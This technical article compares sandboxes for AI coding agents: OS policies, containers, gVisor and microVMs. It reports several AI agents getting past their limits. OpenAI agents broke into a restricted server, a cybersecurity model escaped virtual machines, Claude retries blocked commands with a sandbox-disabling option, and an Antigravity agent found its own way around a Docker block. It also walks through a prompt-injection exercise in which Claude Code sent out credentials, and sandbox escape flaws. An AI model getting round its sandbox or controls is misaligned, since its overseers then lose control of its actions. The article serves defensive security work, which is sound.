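3. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, from which `npm`, `curl` and many other tools learn where the proxy is.
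4. `npm` sends the proxy the name of the server it wants.
5. The proxy compares the name with Ana's lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and a new name normally brings up a prompt.
6. If the name is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses a name that leads only to local addresses, such as services on Ana's own machine.
7. The proxy passes the encrypted traffic in both directions without reading it.

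A program that ignores the environment variables can't connect at all. This blocks malicious code that opens its own connections, but also plain `ssh`, most database drivers and anything that uses UDP, a protocol common in video calls and games.

Because the proxy doesn't read the traffic, it has to rely on the server name the program gives and can't limit what a command does on an allowed site. Anthropic now thinks of allowing a domain as granting access to every function available there, including uploads.

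An experimental setting lets the proxy decrypt traffic so that it can hide credentials, such as a GitHub token, from the agent. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real token when the command sends a request to a host that Ana has approved for that token. This works for environment variables on every supported system, but for files it works only on Linux. A Mac blocks access to the file instead.

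Codex has a similar proxy but doesn't always use it. Its commands have no network access by default. OpenAI warns that if a user turns on access without turning on the proxy, commands can connect to any destination. With the proxy on, Codex on Linux relays traffic out of a closed network namespace, then loads a seccomp filter that stops the command from opening other local sockets.

These restrictions break some of the tools the policy was meant to accommodate. Anthropic lists `docker` and the file watcher `watchman` as incompatible with its sandbox. On a Mac, Git over SSH fails, and GitHub's and Google Cloud's command-line tools may fail to verify certificates. The usual remedy is to run the tool outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Agents can use most compilers and test runners as they are, but the argument that a sandbox policy lets agents work with the user's own tools is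 weaker for tools that contact other services.

### How OpenAI built its Windows sandbox

Windows has no close counterpart to Seatbelt or bubblewrap. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. The team considered three Windows features and rejected them all.

AppContainer isolates an app strongly, confining it to the resources it declares in advance. But Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model calls, so nobody could list all the resources it will need.

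Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Wiesen grants that it is much more secure, but it doesn't contain the user's project and tools, so someone would have to set it up and connect it to the host. Home editions of Windows don't include it.

The third feature, integrity levels, assigns a trust level to each process and file, and a process can't write to a file with a higher level than its own. The team could have run Codex at the low level and given the workspace the same level. But then every other low-level process on the machine could have written to the workspace too.

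So the team built its own sandbox. Windows keeps a list for each file of who may do what with it, and users and groups appear on the list as codes called security identifiers. Windows also accepts identifiers that belong to no real user. The team created one for the sandbox, gave it write access to the workspace, and denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

Commands then ran under a write-restricted token, a Windows credential that allows a write only if both the user and at least one identifier on a short list in the token have permission to write to the file. A command could therefore read what Ana can read but write in far fewer places. None of this required administrator rights.

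Restricting network access was harder, because a Windows Firewall rule requires administrator rights, which the team wanted to avoid. Instead, it set environment variables that pointed network tools at a dead address, made Git's SSH command fail immediately, and put fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts where the shell would find them before the real ones. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory", because any program, even a harmless one, could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Claude Code's proxy uses the same kind of variables, but there the operating system also blocks direct connections.

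The team eventually accepted a setup step with administrator rights, but still needed a firewall rule that would block only the agent. A rule for Ana's account would have cut off network access for all her programs, and a rule for `python.exe` would have done the same for every use of Python. A rule couldn't use the invented identifier in a restricted token either, because the firewall can't match it.

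The redesign therefore runs commands under one of two new Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first. This one change required several others:

- A separate setup program creates the accounts and firewall rules. It also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them.
- The setup program gives the new accounts permission to read common folders, because Windows normally hides one user's files from another.
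- A second new program, the command runner, launches the commands. Codex runs as Ana and couldn't reliably start a restricted process under another account. It now starts the runner under the sandbox account, and the runner creates the restricted token and starts the command.

The result gives Codex the user's real project and tools, with a network block that programs can't simply ignore. But it needs an administrator at setup and leaves extra accounts and changed file permissions on the machine, so it is no longer the lightweight alternative to a container that supporters describe. Codex keeps the first version as a fallback. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the fallback can't enforce every combination of file rules, and Codex refuses to run commands under a policy it can't enforce. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and relies instead on WSL2, Microsoft's built-in Linux environment.

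### Sandlock

Sandlock tries to offer more detailed rules on Linux without needing administrator rights, an image or a daemon. Wang and Zheng divide its rules into two groups by when the answer is known.

Some rules are fixed before a command starts, such as which directories it may write to. Sandlock hands these to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them without further help. Other decisions depend on what the command does, for example which address it tries to contact. For these, Sandlock uses a seccomp feature that pauses a system call and notifies another program, the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox. When a command tries to connect to a server:

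1. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and checks the copy against the list of allowed destinations.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, from its own copy.
4. The command continues with the finished connection.

The supervisor works from its copy of the address because another part of the program might change the original after the check. If the supervisor told the kernel to go ahead with the original call, the kernel would read the address from memory again and could get the changed version.

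The supervisor makes several unusual rules possible. Sandlock can allow a program to fetch a web page but not upload to the same site, though for encrypted traffic the program must trust a certificate that Sandlock supplies. It can hold back all of a command's file changes until someone accepts them. It can also split a task into stages with different rules, so that the stage that reads private data has no network access. The agent's software can tighten the rules while a command is running, for instance by cutting off the network when installation ends and tests begin.

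Salaün gives reasons to be wary of this design. If a separate program makes security decisions about system calls, the sandbox depends on that program as well as on the kernel. The program may wrongly predict what the kernel will do, or have a race condition with the code it is checking. Salaün made Landlock's rules non-programmable, partly to prevent them from leaking information. Wang and Zheng acknowledge the hazards of intercepting system calls and limit them by leaving the fixed rules to the kernel and refusing any call that the supervisor can't check safely. That is a reasonable answer, but the sandbox still relies on the supervisor, which is new code.

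Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial program | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Write requests per second to Redis, a database | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Short network exchange, with the supervisor checking each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

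Sandlock adds about 5 ms to the start of each command, while Docker takes roughly a quarter of a second. Sandlock passed all ten checks of whether it blocked and allowed the right actions, though these were simple cases and not attempts to break out of the sandbox.

Sandlock starts much faster, but this matters less than it may seem because an agent that works in a dev container starts the container once and then runs many commands in it. Wang and Zheng dismiss Sandlock's slower network exchanges because a call to a language model takes between 100 ms and 10 seconds. By the same reasoning, a quarter of a second at start-up is often tolerable. They call their evaluation preliminary, and Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. Both researchers recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

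### Rules that a container cannot state

Supporters of policies often say that they can express finer rules than a container can. For fixed rules about directories, this isn't true. Ana can protect `.git` in Docker with one more option:

```
docker run --rm -it \
  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace \
  -v /home/ana/project/.git:/workspace/.git:ro \
  agent-image bash
```

The `:ro` makes the second mount read-only, as `--ro-bind` does in bubblewrap. A container can use an egress proxy too, as Anthropic's hardened Docker command does. Containers and hand-written policies differ in a few other kinds of rule.

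One is a rule about file names. A project's `.env` files may be in any directory, and a user of Codex can deny them all at once:

```
[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The two asterisks mean "at any depth". On a Mac, Codex turns this into a Seatbelt rule that matches the name whenever a program tries to open a file, so it also covers files that don't exist yet. Docker has no equivalent. On Linux, Codex has to search for matching files before the command starts and cover each one with a mount. This misses files that appear while the command is running, as well as files below the search depth if the user has limited it. A script could do the same search and pass the results to Docker, so a policy has a real advantage here only on a Mac.

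Another is a rule about services on the same machine. Codex can allow a particular local socket by its path, which would let a command use one database and no other service. A container can do this too, since the user can mount only that socket. The difference is larger on a Mac, because SBPL can allow individual macOS services by name, while a Linux container can't use those services at all.

Sandbox permissions can be broader than they look. Claude Code has a setting that allows Apple Events, the messages one Mac program uses to control another. Anthropic warns that a command with this permission can start other applications outside the sandbox.

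Policies have the clearest advantage when the rules must change between commands. Codex and Claude Code set up a sandbox for each command, so an installation can have network access while the tests that follow have none. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the extra hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, the proxy opens those hosts for that command alone and closes them when the command ends.

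Docker fixes a container's mounts when it creates the container. It can disconnect a running container from a network, but this cuts off every program inside. To give each command its own rules, an agent would have to start a new container for each one. It would then have to wait for a container to start before every command, and it would lose any changes outside the mounted directories, such as a system package that the previous command had installed.

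## The case for giving untrusted code its own kernel

A serious bug in the host's kernel can defeat a container or an OS sandbox policy, however careful the rules are. Supporters of a separate kernel therefore keep untrusted code away from the host's kernel as much as possible.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026. The five sandbox engines they studied (the software that does the isolating, such as runc) had 11 between them. This comparison overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security. Code in a container also can't reach much of the affected kernel code, but an attacker needs only one flaw that it can reach.

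### Kernel flaws that containers could reach in 2026

Researchers disclosed one such flaw, Copy Fail, on 29 April 2026. A mistake in the kernel's cryptographic functions let an ordinary program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it was only allowed to read (Docker, 2026). The host and its containers share these copies, so a change in one container could affect the others and the host. Linux kernels had contained the flaw since 2017, and default Docker containers could reach it. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431*.

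More kernel flaws followed Copy Fail. Nine days later, Microsoft's *Active attack* (2026) described Dirty Frag, a flaw in the kernel's networking code that lets an ordinary user become root, and reported a limited number of real attacks. Krčmář's *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* describes GhostLock, which lets code escape from a container and become root. SCTPhantom also allows both, and Antipov's *18 лет в ядре Linux* (2026) reports that it had been in the kernel for 18 years.

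A kernel fix helps only once it is installed. The kernel's developers fixed another container escape, CVE-2026-80521, on 6 August. A security company published a working exploit on 22 September, when Ubuntu still listed its two main long-term versions as vulnerable (Whittaker, 2026, *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*). No attacks had been confirmed at that point.

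Even well-funded companies miss patches. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into a server that was supposed to restrict their network access. OpenAI rebuilt the server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

### When a system call filter stops a kernel flaw

A seccomp filter can protect an unpatched machine if ordinary programs don't need the faulty part of the kernel. Few programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions, so Docker decided to block access to them and succeeded on its second attempt.

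A program reaches these functions through a special type of socket called `AF_ALG`. It normally creates a socket with the `socket` system call, passing the type as a plain number. Docker Engine 29.4.2, released on 1 May, added a check on that number.

But Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, that can create the same sockets. As with `clone3`, the filter can't read the details of the call, so Docker blocked `socketcall` altogether. This cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including SteamCMD, a tool for running game servers.

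Version 29.4.3, released five days later, allowed `socketcall` again and added rules against `AF_ALG` to Docker's AppArmor and SELinux policies. AppArmor and SELinux check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used, so they can block `AF_ALG` sockets and allow the others. Docker kept the seccomp check as a second layer. The SELinux rule works only if the user has turned on Docker's SELinux support. On a machine with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, a program can still reach the flaw through `socketcall` until someone updates the kernel.

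CVE-2026-80521 is a flaw in the kernel's code for Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. If two operations overlapped at the wrong moment, the kernel could use a piece of memory after freeing it. No filter would have been a practical defense, because too many ordinary programs depend on Unix sockets for Docker to block them by default. The remedy is to update the kernel.

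Docker has continued to tighten its defaults. In September it stopped containers from using `socketcall` to open another type of socket, one used to communicate with virtual machines. In November it blocked a group of obsolete socket types in both its seccomp and AppArmor rules.

A bubblewrap policy gets none of these changes unless its author adds them, so it could leave `AF_ALG` open on a machine where Docker blocks it.

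### How gVisor handles system calls

Docker can use gVisor, which Google develops, in place of runc. If Ana has installed gVisor on her Linux machine, she needs only one extra option:

```
docker run --runtime=runsc -it \
  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace agent-image bash
```

`runsc` is gVisor's container runtime. The image and the bind mount work as before, but system calls take a different route. Suppose that a script in the container opens a file:

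1. The script makes the usual Linux system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, the part of gVisor that acts as the kernel.
3. The Sentry handles the call with its own code and its own records of files, processes and connections.
4. If the Sentry needs something from the real machine, it makes a separate request to the host's kernel. A seccomp filter limits it to 84 kinds of system call.

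Under gVisor, a program that requests the kernel version gets `4.19.0-gvisor`, whatever the host is running. The Sentry does not pass unusual requests on to the host, so flaws like Copy Fail largely don't apply, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov note. A hostile program would usually have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry uses.

### How a microVM works

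A virtual machine relies on the processor's own features to separate its memory from the host's. A microVM has few virtual devices and a small kernel, so it starts faster and exposes less code than a full virtual machine. It works like this:

1. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, asks the host's kernel to set aside memory and processor time. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud services, is one such monitor.
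2. A small Linux kernel, the guest kernel, starts in that memory.
3. The untrusted code runs on the guest kernel and sends it every system call.
4. When the guest kernel needs to use the disk or the network, it goes through a simple virtual device, and the monitor carries out the operation on the host. Firecracker's seccomp filter allows the monitor 55 kinds of system call.

A program could still use Copy Fail to become root inside a microVM with an unpatched guest kernel, but the host has its own kernel and its own copies of files in memory. To reach the host, the program would need to exploit another flaw, either in the monitor or in the host's code for running virtual machines.

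Docker Desktop runs containers in a Linux virtual machine on both macOS and Windows, so many people who use containers already have a separate kernel without choosing one. A Linux kernel flaw therefore doesn't directly give a container control of the Mac or PC. But a program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel can reach every other container in it and any folders the host shares. Docker Sandboxes keeps agents apart by running each one in its own microVM.

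### Five sandbox products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products on a single Linux server, each with its default settings. Three use microVMs (arrakis, e2b and microsandbox), one is gVisor itself, and one, Daytona, uses ordinary containers. They assumed that an organisation is running untrusted code on its own machines, and they made six measurements:

- how much of the host's kernel the engine uses;
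- what code in the sandbox can learn about the host;
- which extra Linux restrictions the operator can add;
- how many flaws in the engine are public;
- how quickly the product takes up the engine's fixes;
- how thoroughly the engine's developers use fuzzing, which means automatically testing a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs.

The table gives results for three of these. The first column of numbers shows how many kinds of system call the engine made during a data-processing task, and the second shows how many of 28 checks revealed a detail of the host. The last column covers two years and includes flaws that might allow an escape but have no complete published exploit.

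| Product and engine | Kinds of host system call | Host details revealed | Published engine flaws (escapes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor, a microVM monitor) | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) |
| e2b (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) |
| microsandbox (libkrun, a microVM monitor) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) |
| Daytona (runc) | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) |

MicroVMs clearly rank first on the first two measurements, followed by gVisor and then the container. Daytona revealed details including the host's kernel version and disk serial numbers.

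Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the classes of engine differ clearly in their architecture, while products within a class do not. However, they also checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features linked to past attacks, and one microVM product, arrakis, did worse than the container, Daytona. The code could reach 5 features under gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. These counts are a limited guide to the risk to the host, because the danger of a feature depends partly on which kernel provides it, and in a microVM that is often the guest's. They still show large differences between microVM products. For example, arrakis lets programs inside the guest use the processor's virtualisation features, which exposes more code to attack.

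The comparison also puts containers at a disadvantage because Daytona runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, with most of the usual protections off. Its results therefore don't describe the hardened container that Ana could start. The sample has only one container product and one gVisor product, so it is hard to separate the effect of the engine from the choices of the company using it. The study did not test any OS sandbox policies.

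The findings on updates are more useful for someone choosing a product. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's developers released their recent fixes months before the announcement. But the products built on these engines varied enormously in how soon they took up new versions:

| Product | State in May 2026 |
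|---|---|
| gVisor | Users get the engine's own releases, so there is no added delay. |
| Daytona | The standard installation included every published runc fix from the two-year period. |
| microsandbox | It takes up a new engine version every one to three months. |
| e2b, on the user's own servers | It had used the same Firecracker version for 399 days and lacked a fix that had been available for at least 44. |
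| arrakis | It had used the same Cloud Hypervisor version for more than 471 days and lacked two fixes, one of them available for at least 90. |

E2b also offers a hosted service, but outsiders can't see which version it runs. Arrakis had gone 471 days without changing its engine version, although no single fix had been waiting that long. The engine had 12 releases in that time, one of which fixed a flaw that could let code take over the host. A buyer who looked only for the word "microVM" would have missed this.

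An engine can also have few published flaws because it has had little public testing. The microVM monitor libkrun has no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or independent study of it, so they declined to rank it. Of the five engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its public build system only checks that they compile. An outside auditor found Cloud Hypervisor's most serious recent flaw by hand, in a component that one of those programs was meant to test.

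Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not rank the products overall. For resistance to escapes, they accepted only gVisor without reservations and ruled out Daytona. They did not attempt any escapes, so these judgements rest on each product's design and record.

### SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on a Mac

Most microVM products run on servers. Prasakis built SideKernel to bring the same isolation to a developer's Mac, where the user works with an agent in a terminal. The agent runs on a small Linux kernel inside a microVM and can access only the host files the user has mounted.

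Prasakis assumes that a hostile agent has full rights inside the sandbox, and considers two boundaries. The "south" boundary, between the sandbox and the Mac, protects the Mac's running system and any files the user has not mounted. Controls at the "north" boundary, between the sandbox and the network, should stop the agent from sending out the mounted files or attacking other machines. SideKernel has controls at both boundaries, though Prasakis says they are not equally strong. A separate kernel helps mainly at the south boundary, since an agent can send data over an open network connection without attacking any kernel.

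Prasakis thinks developers often avoid sandboxes because they are awkward to use, and based SideKernel's features on the survey of agent users. Respondents complained that sandboxes were hard to install, that they had to set up their shell, tools and logins again, and that sharing files with the host was cumbersome.

Prasakis next looked at 21 other sandboxes. Only five gave coding agents a terminal in a microVM on a Mac: Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox, Shuru, SmolVM and VibeBox. In 23 tests of whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do an everyday task, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest. Prasakis chose the tests and develops SideKernel, so this isn't independent evidence that SideKernel is the best choice. A sandbox passed a test if the feature existed, even if it was hard to use. Prasakis noted difficulties separately.

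Prasakis is more cautious about comparing microVMs with Seatbelt than with containers, and argues that a fair comparison with Seatbelt depends on the threat model and needs a separate study.

### Why Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork

Anthropic sandboxes its other main agent products differently from Claude Code. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on a server, mainly to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from each other. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, uses a full virtual machine.

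Anthropic chose this for Cowork because it wanted a boundary that would not depend on the user's judgement. A developer can often tell what a shell command will do and decide whether to let it run outside the sandbox, but the office workers who use Cowork usually can't.

Cowork's virtual machine uses Apple's virtualisation software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. It has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. On the host, it can access the folder the user has selected and a `.claude` folder. The user's passwords stay in the host's password store. Users can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they should hold even if the agent becomes root inside the virtual machine.

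In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, and no process outside it could run a command without restrictions. This was a security advantage over Claude Code, which has such a process outside its sandbox. A prompt injection or a tired user might cause that process to make an exception to the sandbox.

But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the part that talks to the model and chooses the next action onto the host, while the code that the agent runs stayed inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls that code's access to files and the network.

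Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the machine broke them, and some had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Users and administrators now have to decide whether to trust each server, as they would any other program they install. The change shows how hard it is to isolate an agent that people want to use with their other software.

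### What a separate kernel costs

Critics of microVMs object first to the startup delay. A command can start almost immediately under a sandbox policy, while a virtual machine has to start a kernel first. Anthropic lists a full virtual machine start as a drawback of Cowork and describes Claude Code's sandbox as low-latency. As with a dev container, the delay matters much less if the agent keeps one machine running for a whole session.

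Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the default guests in e2b and microsandbox each had about half a gigabyte, and the default guest in arrakis had about 19 gigabytes. A guest may not use all of its allotment, but the need for memory still limits how many agents can run on one laptop.

The lack of native tools is a bigger problem for many developers, and it affects Linux microVMs as much as container images. It was one of OpenAI's reasons for rejecting Windows Sandbox. Companies may also object because their security software can't monitor what happens inside a virtual machine.

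gVisor avoids starting a second Linux kernel, but it doesn't support everything that Linux does. Programs that need `io_uring`, for instance, get an error. That particular restriction costs little compared with Docker, whose default filter blocks `io_uring` too.

### Virtual machines have flaws too

On Linux, a virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel, which includes the code that runs virtual machines. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports a flaw, PwnEscape, that defeats their isolation. In 2026, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor both had their first published escape-type flaws of recent years.

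*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), an August post for the security company Trail of Bits, reported that GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity, had escaped from a virtual machine three times.

That result is strong evidence against relying on a virtual machine alone to hold such a model. It is a poor reason to return to a shared kernel, because a model that can escape from a virtual machine would probably find a container or an OS sandbox policy easier to escape. For an ordinary coding agent that might read the wrong file, the result matters much less, and the delay and missing tools may well matter more.

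## What each denies before anyone writes a rule

A separate kernel does not protect a password if the sandbox's rules let a command read it and send it away. Many people never change the default rules. Supporters of containers claim an advantage here because they regard a container as default-deny and a policy as default-allow.

A plain Docker container hides the host's files but leaves the network open. By default, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex block the network but leave the host's files readable.

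### The defaults compared

The table shows what a command can do in each sandbox with its default settings. The Docker column describes a container in which Ana has mounted only her project. The other columns follow Anthropic's sandboxing guide and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, both as of May 2026, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, as of August. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent, and its column describes `permissive-open`, the default Seatbelt profile on a Mac.

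| | Plain Docker container | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | The image and the project | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer | Most of the computer |
| File writes | The container's own files and the project | The working directory | The workspace and temporary directories, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | The project |
| Network | Open | Closed, except to approved domains | Closed | Open |
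| System calls | A filter blocks around 44 | No general filter | On Linux, a filter blocks network calls | Seatbelt rules cover kinds of action instead |
| Local services | No host sockets unless someone mounts one | No local sockets unless a rule allows one | Closed along with the network | Open along with the network |
| Devices | A few basic ones, such as `/dev/null` | No separate rule in the guide | On Linux, a few basic ones | No separate rule in the guide |

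Access to local services depends on the network setting because macOS treats a connection to a local socket as a network operation. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, tested the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor with the network open. Commands in all three could reach the Docker daemon, which could then change files that the sandbox protected. Cursor fixed this. OpenAI treated it as a configuration issue because its current permission model blocks local sockets unless a rule allows them. Gemini CLI's team replied that its documentation already covered the risk.

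Gemini CLI comes with six profiles, which combine three levels of file rules with two network settings. Profiles whose names end in `-open` allow network access, and those ending in `-proxied` send traffic through a proxy. Google describes only the two `strict` profiles as restricting reads. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* (2026), a February analysis of the source code, also listed `-closed` profiles with no network access, but Google's August list doesn't include them.

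The default profile shows why a policy shouldn't be judged by its first line. Google's documentation used to say that the profile allowed everything except writes. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini CLI 0.53.0* (2026), a July release corrected this to say that the profile denies operations by default. But later rules in the profile allow broad reads and outgoing connections, so a command can still steal a password from Ana's home directory. The deny line does block less familiar operations that no later rule allows.

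All of these protections require the sandbox to be running. Codex sandboxes every command from the start, according to Wiesen. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to course slides from UT Austin, and Gemini CLI's has to be turned on with a command-line option or a setting. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, the tool shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. An administrator can make it refuse instead.

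According to Kilo's *Sandboxing*, Kilo, another coding agent, has a safer fallback: it refuses to run a tool if it can't enforce the sandbox. Its sandbox is also off by default, and when on, it blocks the network but not reads. The optional sandbox for Factory's agent, Droid, likewise allows any read that no rule denies. Docker's advantage here is that a command doesn't run if its container fails to start.

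### The exercise with stolen credentials

In a controlled exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like an ordinary task, but one of its setup steps was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee launched Claude Code with it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt.

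The defences in and around the model look for actions that the user didn't ask for. Here the user had supplied the instructions, so the defences had nothing to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that the only reliable defence was the environment, which could block the connection or keep the credentials out of reach.

Suppose that Ana pastes this prompt into an agent, and her credentials are in `/home/ana/.aws`. In a plain Docker container with only her project mounted:

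1. The agent runs a command to read the credentials.
2. The command fails because the file doesn't exist in the container.
3. The agent can contact the outside server, but it has no credentials to send.

In Claude Code's sandbox:

1. The agent runs the same command, and the sandbox lets it read the file.
2. A command tries to connect to the outside server.
3. The proxy finds that the server isn't on Ana's list of approved domains, and Claude Code asks her what to do.
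4. If she refuses, the command can't send the credentials.

The last step is weak because the attacker has already fooled Ana, who may think the connection is part of the task. Most people in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment did not refuse a dangerous command. Companies can avoid the prompt with a setting that automatically blocks every unapproved domain. In Codex, Ana can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox on, so the connection fails.

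Once a command has printed the credentials, they are part of the conversation, and Claude could pass them to a tool outside the sandbox, such as an MCP server. Separate permission rules apply to those tools. The container avoids this because Claude never sees the credentials.

Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile would block neither the read nor the connection.

If the password is instead in Ana's project, for instance in a `.env` file, a command in the container can read it and send it out. A closed network would still stop the command from sending it. A container protects the files that Ana leaves out of it, while a network rule limits where a command can send the files it can read.

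Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the prompt with either defence in place. These outcomes follow from the documented rules, but a test might reveal something the documentation leaves out.

### One change that undoes each defence

Suppose that Ana wants the agent to deploy her project to Amazon's cloud. She adds this option to her `docker run` command:

```
-v /home/ana/.aws:/root/.aws:ro
```

The container now has her credentials and an open network, so the prompt from the exercise would work. The `:ro` flag doesn't help, because stealing the credentials only requires reading the file.

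A product can also add such a mount for its users. Gemini CLI can run in a container instead of under Seatbelt, and Agent Safehouse found that this mode mounts the user's Google Cloud configuration directory as read-only if it exists. It also mounts a Google credentials file if an environment variable points to it. A version of the prompt aimed at Google's cloud could therefore lead Gemini CLI to credentials in a container that Ana thought held only her project.

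In Codex, the equivalent change is to turn on the network so that `npm install` works:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true
```

Commands could already read Ana's credentials, and unless she also turns on the proxy, they can now send them to any server.

In Claude Code, data can leak if Ana approves the attacker's server or lets even one command run outside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it with `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, which normally requires her permission. She can disable this option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, but commands she has listed as exceptions will still run outside the sandbox. Data can also leak through an approved domain if the attacker has an account there.

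People are probably more likely to relax the network rule than to mount their credentials, because many projects download packages, while only some need an agent with access to cloud accounts. Agents also ask for more network access as they work. In the code editor Zed, for example, a user can allow a connection once, for the rest of a conversation, or always. Choosing "always" saves the permission in the user's settings, so it applies to later tasks too.

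Ana can avoid relying on a single rule by closing both. For Docker, she can add `--network none` or use a proxy that allows only a few domains. Docker's own microVM sandboxes for agents block network access by default. For Claude Code, she can put this in the project's settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
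  }
}
```

This blocks commands from reading anything in her home directory except the project. The dot means the project only in the project's own settings file. In her personal settings, it would mean `~/.claude`, so commands couldn't read the project. She would easily notice that mistake because her tools would stop working. Even the correct version may break tools that keep their programs or settings in her home directory.

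Once both rules are in place, the credentials are exposed only if she both mounts them and opens the network.

### Antigravity's default-allow profile

Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent. It has mattered more since 18 June 2026, when Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumer accounts. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs those users to the Antigravity products. Gemini CLI still works with business licences and paid API keys.

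Lisichkin examined the Seatbelt profile in Antigravity build 1.15.8 for Pillar Security in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (2026). The profile began with `(allow default)` and had no rule against one kind of file-system operation, which let a command start a program outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

Parts of the profile looked stricter than they were. For example, one rule allowed a process to send signals (short control messages, such as a request to stop) to other processes in the same sandbox. In a default-deny profile, that rule would allow those signals and no others. Here it restricts nothing, because the first line, `(allow default)`, already allows every signal. Someone who skipped that line could easily read the permissions below it as limits.

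The escape worked only if the user turned off Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is on by default, turned on the terminal sandbox, and let commands run without approval. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. Google accepted the report as a valid vulnerability but downgraded it as difficult to exploit, according to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026).

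The required settings reduce the number of people at risk. But Google's point about tricking the user is less reassuring, because a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage after an agent has followed a bad instruction. Anthropic's exercise also needed a trick, and it worked on an employee of an AI company. Lisichkin adds that people turn on a sandbox and turn off approvals so that they can stop watching the agent. Pillar sells security software for agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but Google accepted the finding.

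Default-allow profiles fail because whoever writes them has to think of every dangerous operation in advance. Cohen and colleagues describe such a profile as "always one entry short". An operating system has many services and ways to start programs, and some are dangerous only in combination. An update can add more, and a default-allow profile permits them until someone writes a rule. kerrnel and rsesek similarly worried that, under an earlier design for Chromium's sandbox, a new version of macOS could expose much more to attack without the developers knowing.

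Agents make these gaps easier to find because they keep trying after a refusal. In a forum post, *Until version 1.21.6 the agent could use docker commands*, an Antigravity user complained that an update had stopped the agent from using Docker in the sandbox. The agent found a workaround on its own, but the user complained that it was inconvenient. Nobody had attacked the machine, and the agent was only trying to finish its work.

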